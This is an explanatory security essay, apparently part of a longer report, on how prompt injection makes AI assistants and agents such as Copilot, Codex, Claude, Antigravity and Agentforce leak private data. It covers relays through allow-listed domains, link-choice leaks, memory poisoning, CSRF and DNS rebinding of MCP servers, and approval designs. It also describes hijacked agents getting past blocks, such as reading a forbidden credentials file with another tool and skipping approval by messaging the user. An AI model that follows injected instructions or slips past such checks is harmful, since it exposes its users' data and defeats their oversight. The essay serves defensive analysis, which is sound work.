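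Three months later, PromptArmor found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could also leak email to a Google Form through an image. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* says the exposed messages included legal correspondence and financial plans. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it. OpenAI's Safe Url check should have refused these images, so it presumably did not cover them, the kind of gap Rehberger had worried about.

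Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default send web traffic only to domains on an allow-list. One of them was Anthropic's own API, which lets other software use Claude and also stores files for customers. An attacker can be a customer, and PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could upload any user file it could access to the attacker's Anthropic account. A shorter list might not have solved the problem, because the list controlled which company received the files but not whose account they went into. Willison's note on the case, dated 14 January 2026, mentions no fix.

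Google's default list for Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, is harder to excuse. It limited which domains the agent's browser could open, but it included webhook.site, a public service that lets anyone create an address and inspect the requests sent to it. Google may have listed it because programmers use such services to test software. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how instructions hidden in a web page about programming could make the agent steal login credentials and private code by putting them in a webhook.site address and opening it.

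A second default failed in the same demonstration. It blocked Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening files that the programmer had excluded from the shared code, including the one that held the credentials. Gemini, the model running the agent, read that file with another tool that the block did not cover.

PromptArmor says Google's approach was to warn users of the risk. On 25 November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data leaks through the browser agent among its "known issues", meaning Google was working on a fix but would not pay researchers for reporting them. He recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

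### A domain that Salesforce no longer owned

Even a carefully chosen allow-list can become unsafe, because a domain can change hands. Salesforce used a CSP to stop its Agentforce assistant from displaying images from untrusted sites, but the list of trusted domains still included one that had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered that domain and could then receive whatever Agentforce sent there. They named the flaw ForcedLeak.

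The untrusted content came through a form on the websites of Salesforce's customers, which potential buyers, known as leads, filled in. Anyone could hide instructions in the form and submit it. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the assistant could put other leads' email addresses into an image URL on the expired domain.

Willison described the case on 26 September 2025. Salesforce first audited and corrected its CSP, then added a control called Trusted URLs that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. The new control is also a list, so it needs the same upkeep. A vendor could automatically check that it still owns its listed domains, which would have caught this mistake. The check would be less useful for other companies' domains, since their services can change while the domain's owner stays the same.

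### An exception in Claude's fetch rule

Anthropic's fetch tool refuses addresses Claude has composed itself, but it allowed Claude to follow links on pages it had already fetched. This exception makes sense for ordinary browsing, but it was safe only if the person who wrote the links could learn nothing from which ones Claude opened.

Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak data even though its tool blocked addresses Claude had composed itself. He built a website that gave Claude a choice of links at each step and told it to choose according to what it knew about the user. Claude had not composed any of these addresses, so the tool opened them, and the sequence of requests spelled out the answer. With one link for each letter, a ten-letter name takes ten requests. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations.

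Rehberger had raised the same objection to OpenAI's Safe Url, but an attacker there could use only addresses that OpenAI's crawler had already recorded. Paul's attack was easier because his website could create new addresses for each step. His attack still shows that a current commercial model can follow such instructions accurately enough to reveal several facts about a person.

By 15 July 2026, when Willison wrote about the attack, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying its staff had already found the problem. The attack was on Claude's chat app, and the fix may not cover the version of the tool that developers use in their own products, because Anthropic's developer documentation has listed earlier fetch results as an accepted source of addresses. The tool's optional limit on pages per request would cut short such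 a leak.

### ReLeak: three more routes out of Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research team returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot the following summer. Cato reported three more zero-click leaks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced them on 3 December 2026. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them.

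In one leak, the browser again loaded an image through a permitted Microsoft service, Bing, and Bing's servers passed the private data to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 15 November, about three months after Cato's last report.

Bing was on the list that Ravia published in 2025, and Varonis had already used it to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a one-click leak that could expose emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. The leak relied partly on server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server request an address the outsider chooses. Varonis' researchers, quoted in *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool*, said the flaw in Bing was "hiding in plain sight behind a CSP allowlist entry". TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*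 reports that Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026. Cato reported its own Bing leak within about two months, so Microsoft seems to have closed one relay without ruling out others on the same domain.

Another ReLeak route used files. Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address, and Microsoft's servers requested the link when they later processed the file in the background. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, written for the Russian news site SecurityLab, that in tests the data leaked one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The CSP on the chat page had no effect on this request, as with link previews in messaging apps. Microsoft fixed this route on 11 November.

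The remaining route went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. Each program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from other systems. Microsoft says in its documentation that these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and that this prevents data exfiltration. Cato's researchers got past the block and sent private data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September. Antipov reports that a review raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10.

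This is the most troubling of the three for anyone who relies on deterministic restrictions. A rule that blocks all outside traffic leaves no domains to overlook and requires no judgement about which sites are safe, but it still depends on software that can contain mistakes. Rubrik, another security company, had reported a separate escape from Copilot's sandbox in August, according to *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026). The code interpreter is also available to agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

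Cato used AI agents to write tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Ravia had described the search for EchoLeak's relay as tedious. If agents can do much of that work, long lists of permitted services will become riskier, because attackers will be able to examine every entry.

Cato sells AI security products, and Ravia's report on EchoLeak ends by promoting Aim's. Most of the others who found these flaws are also security companies with something to sell. They have a reason to make the dangers sound large, as Gruss did when he told Goldman that he would be "terrified" to run a company adopting AI agents. There is little doubt that the flaws were real, because Microsoft, Salesforce, Superhuman, OpenAI and Anthropic all changed their products. Reddy and Gujral, at George Washington University, had no part in finding EchoLeak, but their account of the attack relies heavily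 on Aim's.

None of these reports measures how often data leaks in practice. Researchers tend to study popular products and publish the attacks that work, and nobody counts the attempts that fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, says Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak. But a customer would have had trouble noticing one, because in two of the three attacks the data left through Microsoft's own servers.

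### Would better lists have been enough?

A shorter or better-maintained allow-list would have stopped about half of these leaks. Checking the exact address, as Safe Url does, would have stopped roughly the same ones without requiring anyone to identify the dangerous domains. The table covers each remedy separately. Its answers are inferences from how the leaks worked, since nobody has tested the remedies against them.

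| Leak | Would a better list of domains have stopped it? | Would checking the exact address have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, without the Teams and SharePoint domains | Yes |
| Superhuman | Yes, without docs.google.com | Yes |
| Antigravity | Yes, without webhook.site | Yes |
| ForcedLeak | Yes, without the expired domain | Yes |
| ReLeak, image | Yes, without Bing | Yes |
| ReLeak, saved file | No, because the browser's list did not govern the request | Only if Microsoft also checked links in saved files |
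| ReLeak, code interpreter | No, because the rule already banned all destinations | No, because the code made its own connection |
| Claude Cowork | Only by blocking Anthropic's own API | No, because the data was in an upload, not an address |
| Claude's fetch tool | Only by restricting Claude to chosen websites | Partly, because choices between known addresses still reveal something |

The lists made the attackers' work harder. Without a CSP, Aim could have used any server instead of needing the relay on Teams. Noma had to find an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. A vendor that removed its list because of these cases would bring back the simple image leaks of 2023.

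It is easier to see now that an allowed domain could leak data than it would have been when the vendors wrote their lists. Somebody at Microsoft would have had to know that one of the many services on Teams would forward a request to any address. Willison says that a developer can safely rely on a list if its domains "absolutely cannot be used for exfiltrating data", but he calls choosing them "a tricky proposition". This is especially hard for a company like Microsoft or Google, whose domains host many services built by different teams. A vendor that needs to show only the images it generates can serve them from a domain used for nothing else.

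Cowork's case is a stronger objection to domain allow-lists. The agent presumably needs Anthropic's API to work, so Anthropic could not simply remove it from the list. A rule would also have to check that the agent was using the customer's own account, because a domain name only identifies who runs a service. Large services hold data for millions of customers who have no reason to trust each other.

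Gruss thinks controls on outgoing data will not be enough in the long run. He told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Ravia similarly argues that an email from outside a company should not be able to direct the model's attention to the company's private data. If a product could enforce that separation, a forgotten domain on the allow-list would matter much less, because a hijacked model would have nothing private to send.

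Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two kinds of content, and suggest marking external text with tags that tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Tags can't guarantee that the model will comply, and tags alone prevented no leaks in the eBay experiment. A stricter version would keep outside email away from the model whenever it handles internal files. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some situations. Under such a restriction, a stranger's email could not hijack the assistant while it worked on Ruth's accounts, but the assistant also could not check her supplier's emailed invoice against them.

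## How can another website make an assistant act for its user?

Through cross-site request forgery (CSRF), another website may be able to make a user's browser send a command to their assistant, even if the assistant never reads a hostile email. Ordinary websites have had good defences against CSRF for years, but those defences assume that opening a link is harmless, which wasn't true for some assistants.

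### How ordinary websites stop forged requests

Suppose Ruth is logged in to her flour supplier's website, where customers can change their weekly order. She then opens a page on another website, whose author has hidden a form in it. The form automatically submits a request to the supplier's site to change her order from four sacks to forty. Ruth's browser attaches the supplier's cookie to the request, so it appears to come from her.

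The supplier can stop this with a secret token. Its server puts a long random value in the order form it sends to Ruth and refuses any order that comes back without that value. The joke page can't copy the token, because browsers don't let one site read another site's pages.

The supplier can also check where the request came from. When a page submits a form, the browser adds an Origin header that names the page's site. A newer header, Sec-Fetch-Site, describes how that site relates to the supplier's, with values such as "same-origin" or "cross-site". The browser sets both headers, and code on the joke page can't change them.

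The third defence is to withhold the cookie. A site can give each of its cookies a SameSite setting, which has three possible values:

- **Strict:** the browser leaves the cookie out of every request that another site starts.
- **Lax:** the browser also sends the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link from another site, so Ruth is still logged in when she arrives from a search engine.
- **None:** the browser may send the cookie with any request, including forged ones.

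"Site" here usually means a whole registered domain, so a hostile page on one subdomain can still forge requests to another.

Chrome and Edge treat a cookie with no SameSite setting as Lax. For the first two minutes after a site sets such a cookie, they still send it with forms submitted from other sites, because some login systems need this. Firefox and Safari have not adopted this default. They restrict cookies for images and frames embedded in another site's page, but a forged form that opens the supplier's site in the main window can still carry Ruth's login cookie.

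The web development tools Django, Ruby on Rails, Laravel and Spring Security include CSRF protection in their standard setup, but developers who use Express or Flask have to add it themselves. Developers can also exempt particular addresses from the protection, and they often do so for addresses that other programs call.

The standard protections mostly don't apply to requests that only open a page. By convention, opening a page changes nothing, so developers who want people to be able to link to their site have no reason to block those requests.

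### A forged instruction that stays in memory

In October 2025, the browser-security company LayerX reported that a hostile web page could use a forged request to add an instruction to ChatGPT's memory, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user. If a user who was logged in to ChatGPT followed a link to the page, it made the browser send the request, and ChatGPT accepted it as the user's own. Because ChatGPT consults its memory in later conversations, a single forged request could affect those too.

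The instruction then applied on every device where the victim used the account. Closing the hostile page did not remove it. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) notes that the instruction would remain until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. A prankster could use such a flaw to make ChatGPT recommend one brand of flour to Ruth for months.

In a more serious demonstration by LayerX, a user asked ChatGPT for a program after the forged request, and ChatGPT included in it a command to download and run code from an outside server. LayerX calls this remote code execution, but the victim still had to run the program. ChatGPT also displayed a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss.

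LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI. It withheld the details an attacker would need to reproduce the attack, so outsiders can't tell which defence was missing. ChatGPT may have failed to check a token or the request's origin, or its cookie may have had a permissive setting. Neither The Hacker News nor ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI’s Atlas* included a response from OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have announced a fix.

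The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, but LayerX argued that users of Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, were in more danger. Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default, so a forged request can always use that login. LayerX also claimed that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing, where a fake or hostile page deceives its visitor. In LayerX's test, Atlas stopped 6 of 103 malicious pages (5.8%), while Edge had stopped 53% and Chrome 47%.

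These figures come from a company that sells browser protection, and they don't support the headline number of 90% very well. The share of pages that Atlas let through was about twice Edge's and 78% higher than Chrome's, so neither comparison gives 90%. The Edge and Chrome results also came from an earlier round of testing, and malicious pages can change or disappear quickly. Atlas may well have had weak phishing protection, but that is separate from the CSRF flaw, which OpenAI would have to fix in ChatGPT itself.

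### Links that carry a prompt

Several assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. This lets a browser's search box, or a button on another website, open the assistant with a question already typed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reported that ChatGPT submitted the question as soon as the page opened. An attacker could get a victim to open such a link and so give ChatGPT a command in the victim's name, such as to remember something or to read a hostile web page.

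Standard CSRF defences are poorly suited to this attack. The victim follows an ordinary link, so the browser sends SameSite=Lax cookies with the request. ChatGPT's own page then submits the prompt, which would carry the correct origin and any secret token, so the request looks legitimate when it reaches the part of the service that runs prompts.

The remedy is to check the origin earlier, when the page opens. OpenAI improved its Safe Url check and added protections against automatic submission that use the Sec-Fetch-Site header. The header lets the software treat a link on a stranger's website differently from an address that the user typed. However, it may not identify a stranger's link that the user opens from a desktop email program, because the browser did not receive the link from a web page. Under a stricter rule, the software would put the prompt in the text box and always wait for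 the user to press Enter.

OpenAI took almost three months to fix the flaw, which Tenable reported on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that every user had the fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem was still there. OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas two days later and confirmed the final changes on 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish.

The Atlas browser had a related problem with its address bar, which accepts both web addresses and prompts. According to ITPro, the security company NeuralTrust found that an attacker could write text that looked like a web address but was not a valid one. When the user pasted it into the bar, Atlas treated it as a prompt from the user and applied fewer safety checks than it did to text from a web page. An origin check would not have solved this, because the user had entered the text even though someone else wrote it.

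### SearchLeak and CoSnitch in Microsoft Copilot

SearchLeak, the one-click leak through Bing described in the previous section, also began with a prompt in a link. The link opened the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was supposed to search the user's emails and files for the words in the address. Varonis found that Copilot followed those words as instructions. It did not restrict them to a search query or require the user to confirm them. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so a filter for suspicious domains would have been unlikely to block it.

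Another check ran too late. Microsoft's software converted any formatting code in a reply into plain text, which would have stopped an image from loading, but it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of a reply before the browser displays it.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) states that the company had fully mitigated the flaw and knew of no attacks using it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the industry's standard severity scale. Microsoft didn't disclose in the advisory what it had changed. Fixing either the late conversion or the relay through Bing would have stopped this leak, but a link could still have carried instructions to Copilot.

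The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes an earlier flaw, called Reprompt, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It also used a prompt in a link. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised to find that the technique worked in the business version, which is supposed to have stronger protections.

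Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. Normally, a link could only fill in the text box, and the user had to press Enter to send the prompt. This was a sensible default, but an undocumented option in the link's address made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page opened. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

Varonis researchers learned of the option by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt in a link could not run automatically. Copilot's answers included the option's name and a description of the protections that were meant to disable it. The researchers tried the option, and it worked. A user confirmation protects only the routes that lead to it, and Microsoft's software still contained a route that skipped it.

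Copilot lacked two other checks. Its tool for reading web pages would open an address containing the victim's private data, the fetch-tool problem covered earlier. Copilot also let web pages write to its memory. If a user asked for a summary of a page with hidden instructions, Copilot could save one of them for use in all later conversations. Changing the password did not remove the instruction, because it was stored in the account. The user had to delete it from the memory settings.

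Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rated its severity 8.8, higher than SearchLeak, partly because an attacker could alter data as well as read it. Again, Microsoft found no sign of real attacks and did not explain the fix. Varonis sells data-security products and describes the flaw as a threat to "enterprises", although it was in the consumer version. But Microsoft confirmed the flaw, and its advisory also credits two researchers from outside Varonis, one of them a Microsoft employee.

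CoSnitch's memory flaw had the same result as the one LayerX reported, but the hostile page only had to contain text that Copilot would read. The page sent no forged request, so standard CSRF defences would not have prevented the problem.

### Tool servers on the user's own computer

Some assistants use tools that run on the user's computer, such as a small Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that lets a programmer's coding assistant read project files or search a database. The assistant can start some of these servers itself and exchange text with them directly, so websites cannot reach them. Others accept web requests at localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. These servers may not require a password, on the assumption that only programs on the same computer can reach them. But those programs include the browser, which runs code from every page the user opens.

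Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies. DNS rebinding gets around this because a browser identifies a site by its name. The owner of a hostile site waits for the page to load, then changes the name's address to that of the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats the page and a server on that computer as the same site, so it lets the page send requests to the server and read the replies.

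This differs slightly from CSRF because the browser doesn't need to attach a login. The server trusts the request because it came from the user's computer. The defence is almost the same, though. Each request has a Host header containing the site name from the requested URL, which is still the hostile site's name after rebinding. A server that accepts only localhost in that header can refuse the request, and it can check the Origin header as well.

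Model Context Protocol (2025), the 25 November version of the specification, already required servers to refuse any request with an invalid Origin header and advised local servers to listen only on localhost. Model Context Protocol (2026), the 28 July version, keeps both rules. However, most developers build servers with a software kit, and the project's official kits did not apply the origin check by default.

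A week after the November specification, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2025-66414*, which covers the TypeScript kit, and *CVE-2025-66416*, which covers the Python kit. Both kits included protection against DNS rebinding, but it was off unless the developer enabled it. With the protection off, a hostile website could have used any tool offered by a local server that accepted web requests without a login. The entries classify the weakness as an insecure default.

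Advisories for the kits in other languages followed. *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), from OSV, an open database of software flaws, describes the same default in the Go kit. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0189* (2026) reports that the Rust kit did not check the Host header, and Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* reports that the Java kit did not check the Origin header, "in violation of the MCP specification".

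| Official MCP kit | Earlier behaviour | Version with the fix | Advisory published |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 |
| Python | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 |
| Go | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 | 2 April 2026 |
| Rust | No Host check | 1.4.0 | 29 April 2026 |
| Java | No Origin check | 1.0.0, but perhaps still off by default | 2026 |

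The Java entry is uncertain because Kehrlann (2026), who proposed the new check in February, wrote that the default would stay permissive. If the released version kept that default, a developer could install the fix and still have no protection. Servers built with the Spring AI framework were safe throughout because it does its own origin checks.

A corrected default in a kit also protects a server only if its developer updates the kit. Developers who use a different kit may not get the correction. OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) shows that mcp-go, a separate library, had no Host check until version 0.56.0, which OSV listed in August 2026.

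Even the official Python kit had an outdated WebSocket connection method that checked neither header, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* describes. Few servers should be affected, because developers had to add this method deliberately. The July 2026 fix made a check available, but upgrading alone does not turn it on, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59950*.

Similarly, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11624*, version 0.25.0 of MCP Toolbox for Databases let users restrict which hosts could connect, but still accepted all hosts by default to avoid breaking existing setups. It displayed a warning at startup instead.

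Browsers have begun to provide some of this protection. Chrome 142 began asking for the user's permission before a public website could contact a local address (Chromestatus, *Intent to Extend Experiment*). Visualware (2026), a maker of network-testing software, dates that version to October 2025 and says Chrome 147 extended the rule to WebSockets in April 2026. Edge, Brave and Opera also apply the rule because they share Chrome's code, but Firefox and Safari did not enforce it that spring.

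The browser's rule helps protect a local server that has no checks of its own, but only if the user refuses the permission request. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* quotes the prompt as asking to "Look for and connect to any device on your local network". A programmer might not guess from this wording that a website is trying to use her coding tools. A Host check doesn't require her to make that decision.

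### How similar are CSRF and prompt injection?

Prompt injection and cross-site request forgery (CSRF) both misuse the user's authority. Singh and colleagues group prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, a category that also includes CSRF.

The server can verify which website a request came from by checking the Origin header with ordinary software before it acts. An uncompromised browser writes this header, and a hostile page cannot alter it. The check is deterministic, so the attacker can't get past it with clever wording. It works only against web pages, though. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the TypeScript kit, the check lets through any request without the header, because programs other than browsers don't send one. A malicious program already running on the computer could therefore get past it.

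A model's input has role tags, but no software makes the model obey them, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style could affect the model more than its tag. A vendor could also attach a secret token to Ruth's messages and tell the model to follow instructions only from text that carried it. A stranger couldn't guess the token, but this defense would have the same weakness, because the check would depend on the model, which might follow the stranger's text anyway.

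Checking the model's output doesn't show where an instruction came from. If Ruth's assistant sends a request to delete an email, the mail server can verify that the request came from her assistant and that she is logged in, but not whether her message or something the assistant had read prompted it.

A hijacked assistant can defeat a website's CSRF defences. Suppose Ruth's assistant can operate her browser, and it follows instructions on a hostile page to change her flour order. It opens the supplier's site, fills in the real form and submits it. The request passes the site's CSRF checks because it has a valid token, the correct origin and Ruth's cookie. Singh and colleagues write that adding LLMs to web applications can "re-enable" CSRF. A hijacked browser agent could produce the same result without forging a request.

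In this respect prompt injection is closer to cross-site scripting, which Singh and colleagues also compare it with. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a hostile script into a trusted site's page, and the script can then send requests that pass the site's CSRF checks. An injected instruction likewise acts from inside an assistant that other software trusts. An assistant following the instruction can also read private data and decide what to do next, whereas a typical forged request is a single command that the attacker wrote in advance without seeing the victim's account.

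The SameSite setting is a better model for protecting assistants than the origin check. It makes the browser withhold the login cookie from a whole class of requests, without having to determine whether a particular request is hostile. David C's rule about reducing the model's privileges works the same way. When the software around the model adds a stranger's email to the input, it could withhold the tools that send or delete mail for the rest of that task.

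This kind of protection interferes more with an assistant's useful work than with a website's. The flour supplier loses almost nothing by refusing orders submitted from other sites, because its customers use its own form. Ruth's assistant has to act on strangers' text to be useful. When she asks it to put the supplier's delivery date in her calendar, the date comes from the email, so a rule that withheld calendar access after the assistant read the email would block her request.

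## What may an assistant do without asking its user?

Requiring Ruth's approval for an action interferes less with her work than withholding tools from her assistant. The software pauses for her approval because she knows whether she wanted the action.

An assistant that asked permission for every action would save its user little work, so vendors decide in advance which actions run automatically, which need the user's consent, and which the user has to perform herself.

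### How ChatGPT sorts actions

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT makes low-risk changes without asking. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
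- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT does whatever the app supports without further prompts.

The default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", applies unless the user, her employer or an app-specific setting overrides it. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", but a user may be able to choose it for a single app.

OpenAI says an action may need review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, creating or editing a file, changing who has access to something, and buying something, which cover most of what an assistant might write. Todoist, a to-do list service, tells its customers that ChatGPT asks before writing anything to their lists. But OpenAI does not list the low-risk actions, so Ruth can't tell beforehand whether a new calendar entry will need her approval.

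Reading gets less protection, presumably because ChatGPT treats most of it as low-risk. A prompt before every mailbox search would be tiresome, and reading an email doesn't by itself disclose it to anyone. However, reading can expose the assistant to injected instructions, so this default relies heavily on controls over what the assistant does afterward.

The settings also have gaps that an administrator might not expect. OpenAI warns that restricting an app's live actions may not restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from data it has already synced. Companies can also set up workspace agents inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that any action that writes data needs human approval by default, but the agent's author can change this, so colleagues who use the agent depend on the author's choice.

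### Who presses Send?

An email can carry private data to anyone, so vendors tend to treat sending one as a sensitive action. In Outlook's "Draft with Copilot" feature, Copilot only writes the text, and the user has to approve it and send the email herself. Microsoft relies on this kind of consent where it can't sufficiently detect or block the harm in other ways. It concedes that asking for consent makes the product less convenient, but says it can be very effective against data exfiltration and unwanted actions.

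Other assistants send the email themselves once the user agrees. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* explains that Work, the company's agent for office tasks, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service.

These two designs differ in how much they show the user. Outlook shows her the whole draft, as it would if she had written it herself. An approval prompt may show only a description of the action, and her consent means little if the description omits the dangerous part.

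### An email to yourself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's own access to files and messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork sent messages without asking permission when the recipient was the user, and that no user setting changed this. Willison wrote about the finding on 26 May 2026.

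The exception could still expose private data, even though the message goes only from Ruth to herself. The message could include images from outside websites, and opening it in Outlook or Teams could cause a request to those sites. As with images in chat replies, the image addresses could contain the private data.

Cowork could also obtain download links that anyone could use without logging in. PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could put these links into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, the outsider received the links and could download the files.

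In PromptArmor's test, the injected instructions were in a skill, a file an agent reads to learn how to do a particular task. People often download skills from the internet. When the user asked Cowork to review her week's work, the attack succeeded in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, leaked more documents than the model Cowork chose automatically, because it searched more thoroughly. Cowork's record of the task listed the Teams message but didn't show the harmful content.

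Five trials is a small sample, and a skill is an easy place to hide instructions because the agent is supposed to follow what it contains. PromptArmor says the attack does not depend on where the instructions come from, but the same text in an email might have worked less often. But people schedule tasks like a weekly review to run automatically, in which case the leak could recur every week with nobody watching.

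The approval rule depended only on who would receive the message, not on what Outlook or Teams would do when displaying it. Microsoft could have blocked this route by asking users to approve these messages too, or by removing external images from anything the agent writes.

PromptArmor published the problem as a risk of the design rather than a specific bug. It suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. But this also greatly limits employees, who can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't download, print or sync them or open them in Word or Excel.

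### Dots and Muse

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Both are personal agents that can work on a user's behalf for long periods, so the user may be absent when a decision comes up. ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI feature that operates websites, has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites, but a user can't do that for an agent that works all night.

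According to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a dot uses read-only tools for its unprompted work. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. This is a sensible point to ask for approval, since the dot had not yet changed anything outside its own workspace. But read-only tools can still leak data. The ShadowLeak attack got data out of ChatGPT through a tool for reading web pages.

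Each ChatGPT dot has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) summarises OpenAI's rules for this browser. With the "Always ask" setting, the dot needs permission to open each new site. Xcelcor advises users to "keep" this setting, which suggests that it is the default. OpenAI recommends against "Always allow".

Since 2 December, a dot has also been able to log in with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays logged in until the session expires. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and the user has to take over completely to transfer money or change a password. Users can also add their own rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

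Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet get the most specific prompt. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. According to OpenAI's release notes for 13 November, neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card number. The feature is available first to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

Meta puts a separate system called Sentinel between its AI agent Muse and the outside world. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse can propose an action, but Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The user can give permission to read without permission to write, or limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta told SiliconANGLE that the agent can't override Sentinel, so a hijacked model could not skip asking the user on its own.

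Sentinel's reliability depends on how it makes its decisions. If it only compares each action with the permissions the user has given, it is a deterministic restriction. However, Fast Company Middle East calls Sentinel an "agent". If another model decides which actions are sensitive, an attacker might be able to mislead that model too.

The press accounts also differ slightly on when Muse needs approval. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says only that such actions "can require" approval. Both may be right, because Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

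### Code that can reach the internet

Programs the model writes can make their own web requests, so vendors also have to decide what network access to give them. Microsoft blocks all traffic from Copilot's code interpreter, although Cato's researchers found a way past the block.

OpenAI's Codex lets the developer decide whether it has network access. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that developers "can grant" this access, which implies that Codex starts without it. A developer who turns it on can restrict it to chosen domains and certain types of request. For example, she could let Codex request pages but not upload files, though data could still leak through the web addresses it requests. The list of domains also needs care, because Claude Cowork's default list allowed files to be sent out through Anthropic's own API.

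In the Codex settings, OpenAI labels network access "Elevated Risk" and explains what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. It plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers the safeguards good enough.

ChatGPT Canvas asks later than Codex does, when a program in its sandbox tries to communicate in an unexpected way. The user then decides about that one request, whereas a Codex developer decides about all future requests in advance. But a developer can be expected to know which sites her program needs, while someone who asked Canvas for a loan calculator may have no idea why the calculator is trying to contact a server.

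A useful prompt would show her what is about to leave, as OpenAI does when Safe Url asks a user to confirm a request.

Coding agents on a programmer's own computer raise a similar problem with files. Mistral's agent, Vibe, asks before any tool reads, writes or runs a command outside the project's folder, unless the programmer has chosen to approve every tool call automatically. Vibe also has a check for .env files, which often hold passwords, and it applies even to tools with standing permission. The agent in Google's Antigravity got around a similar block.

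Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes three modes for its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes. In one, the agent asks the user before every tool call, and in another it bypasses these prompts. The third, "Run safe defaults", automatically approves reading and a list of permitted commands, but requires the agent to ask before it edits a file or runs anything else.

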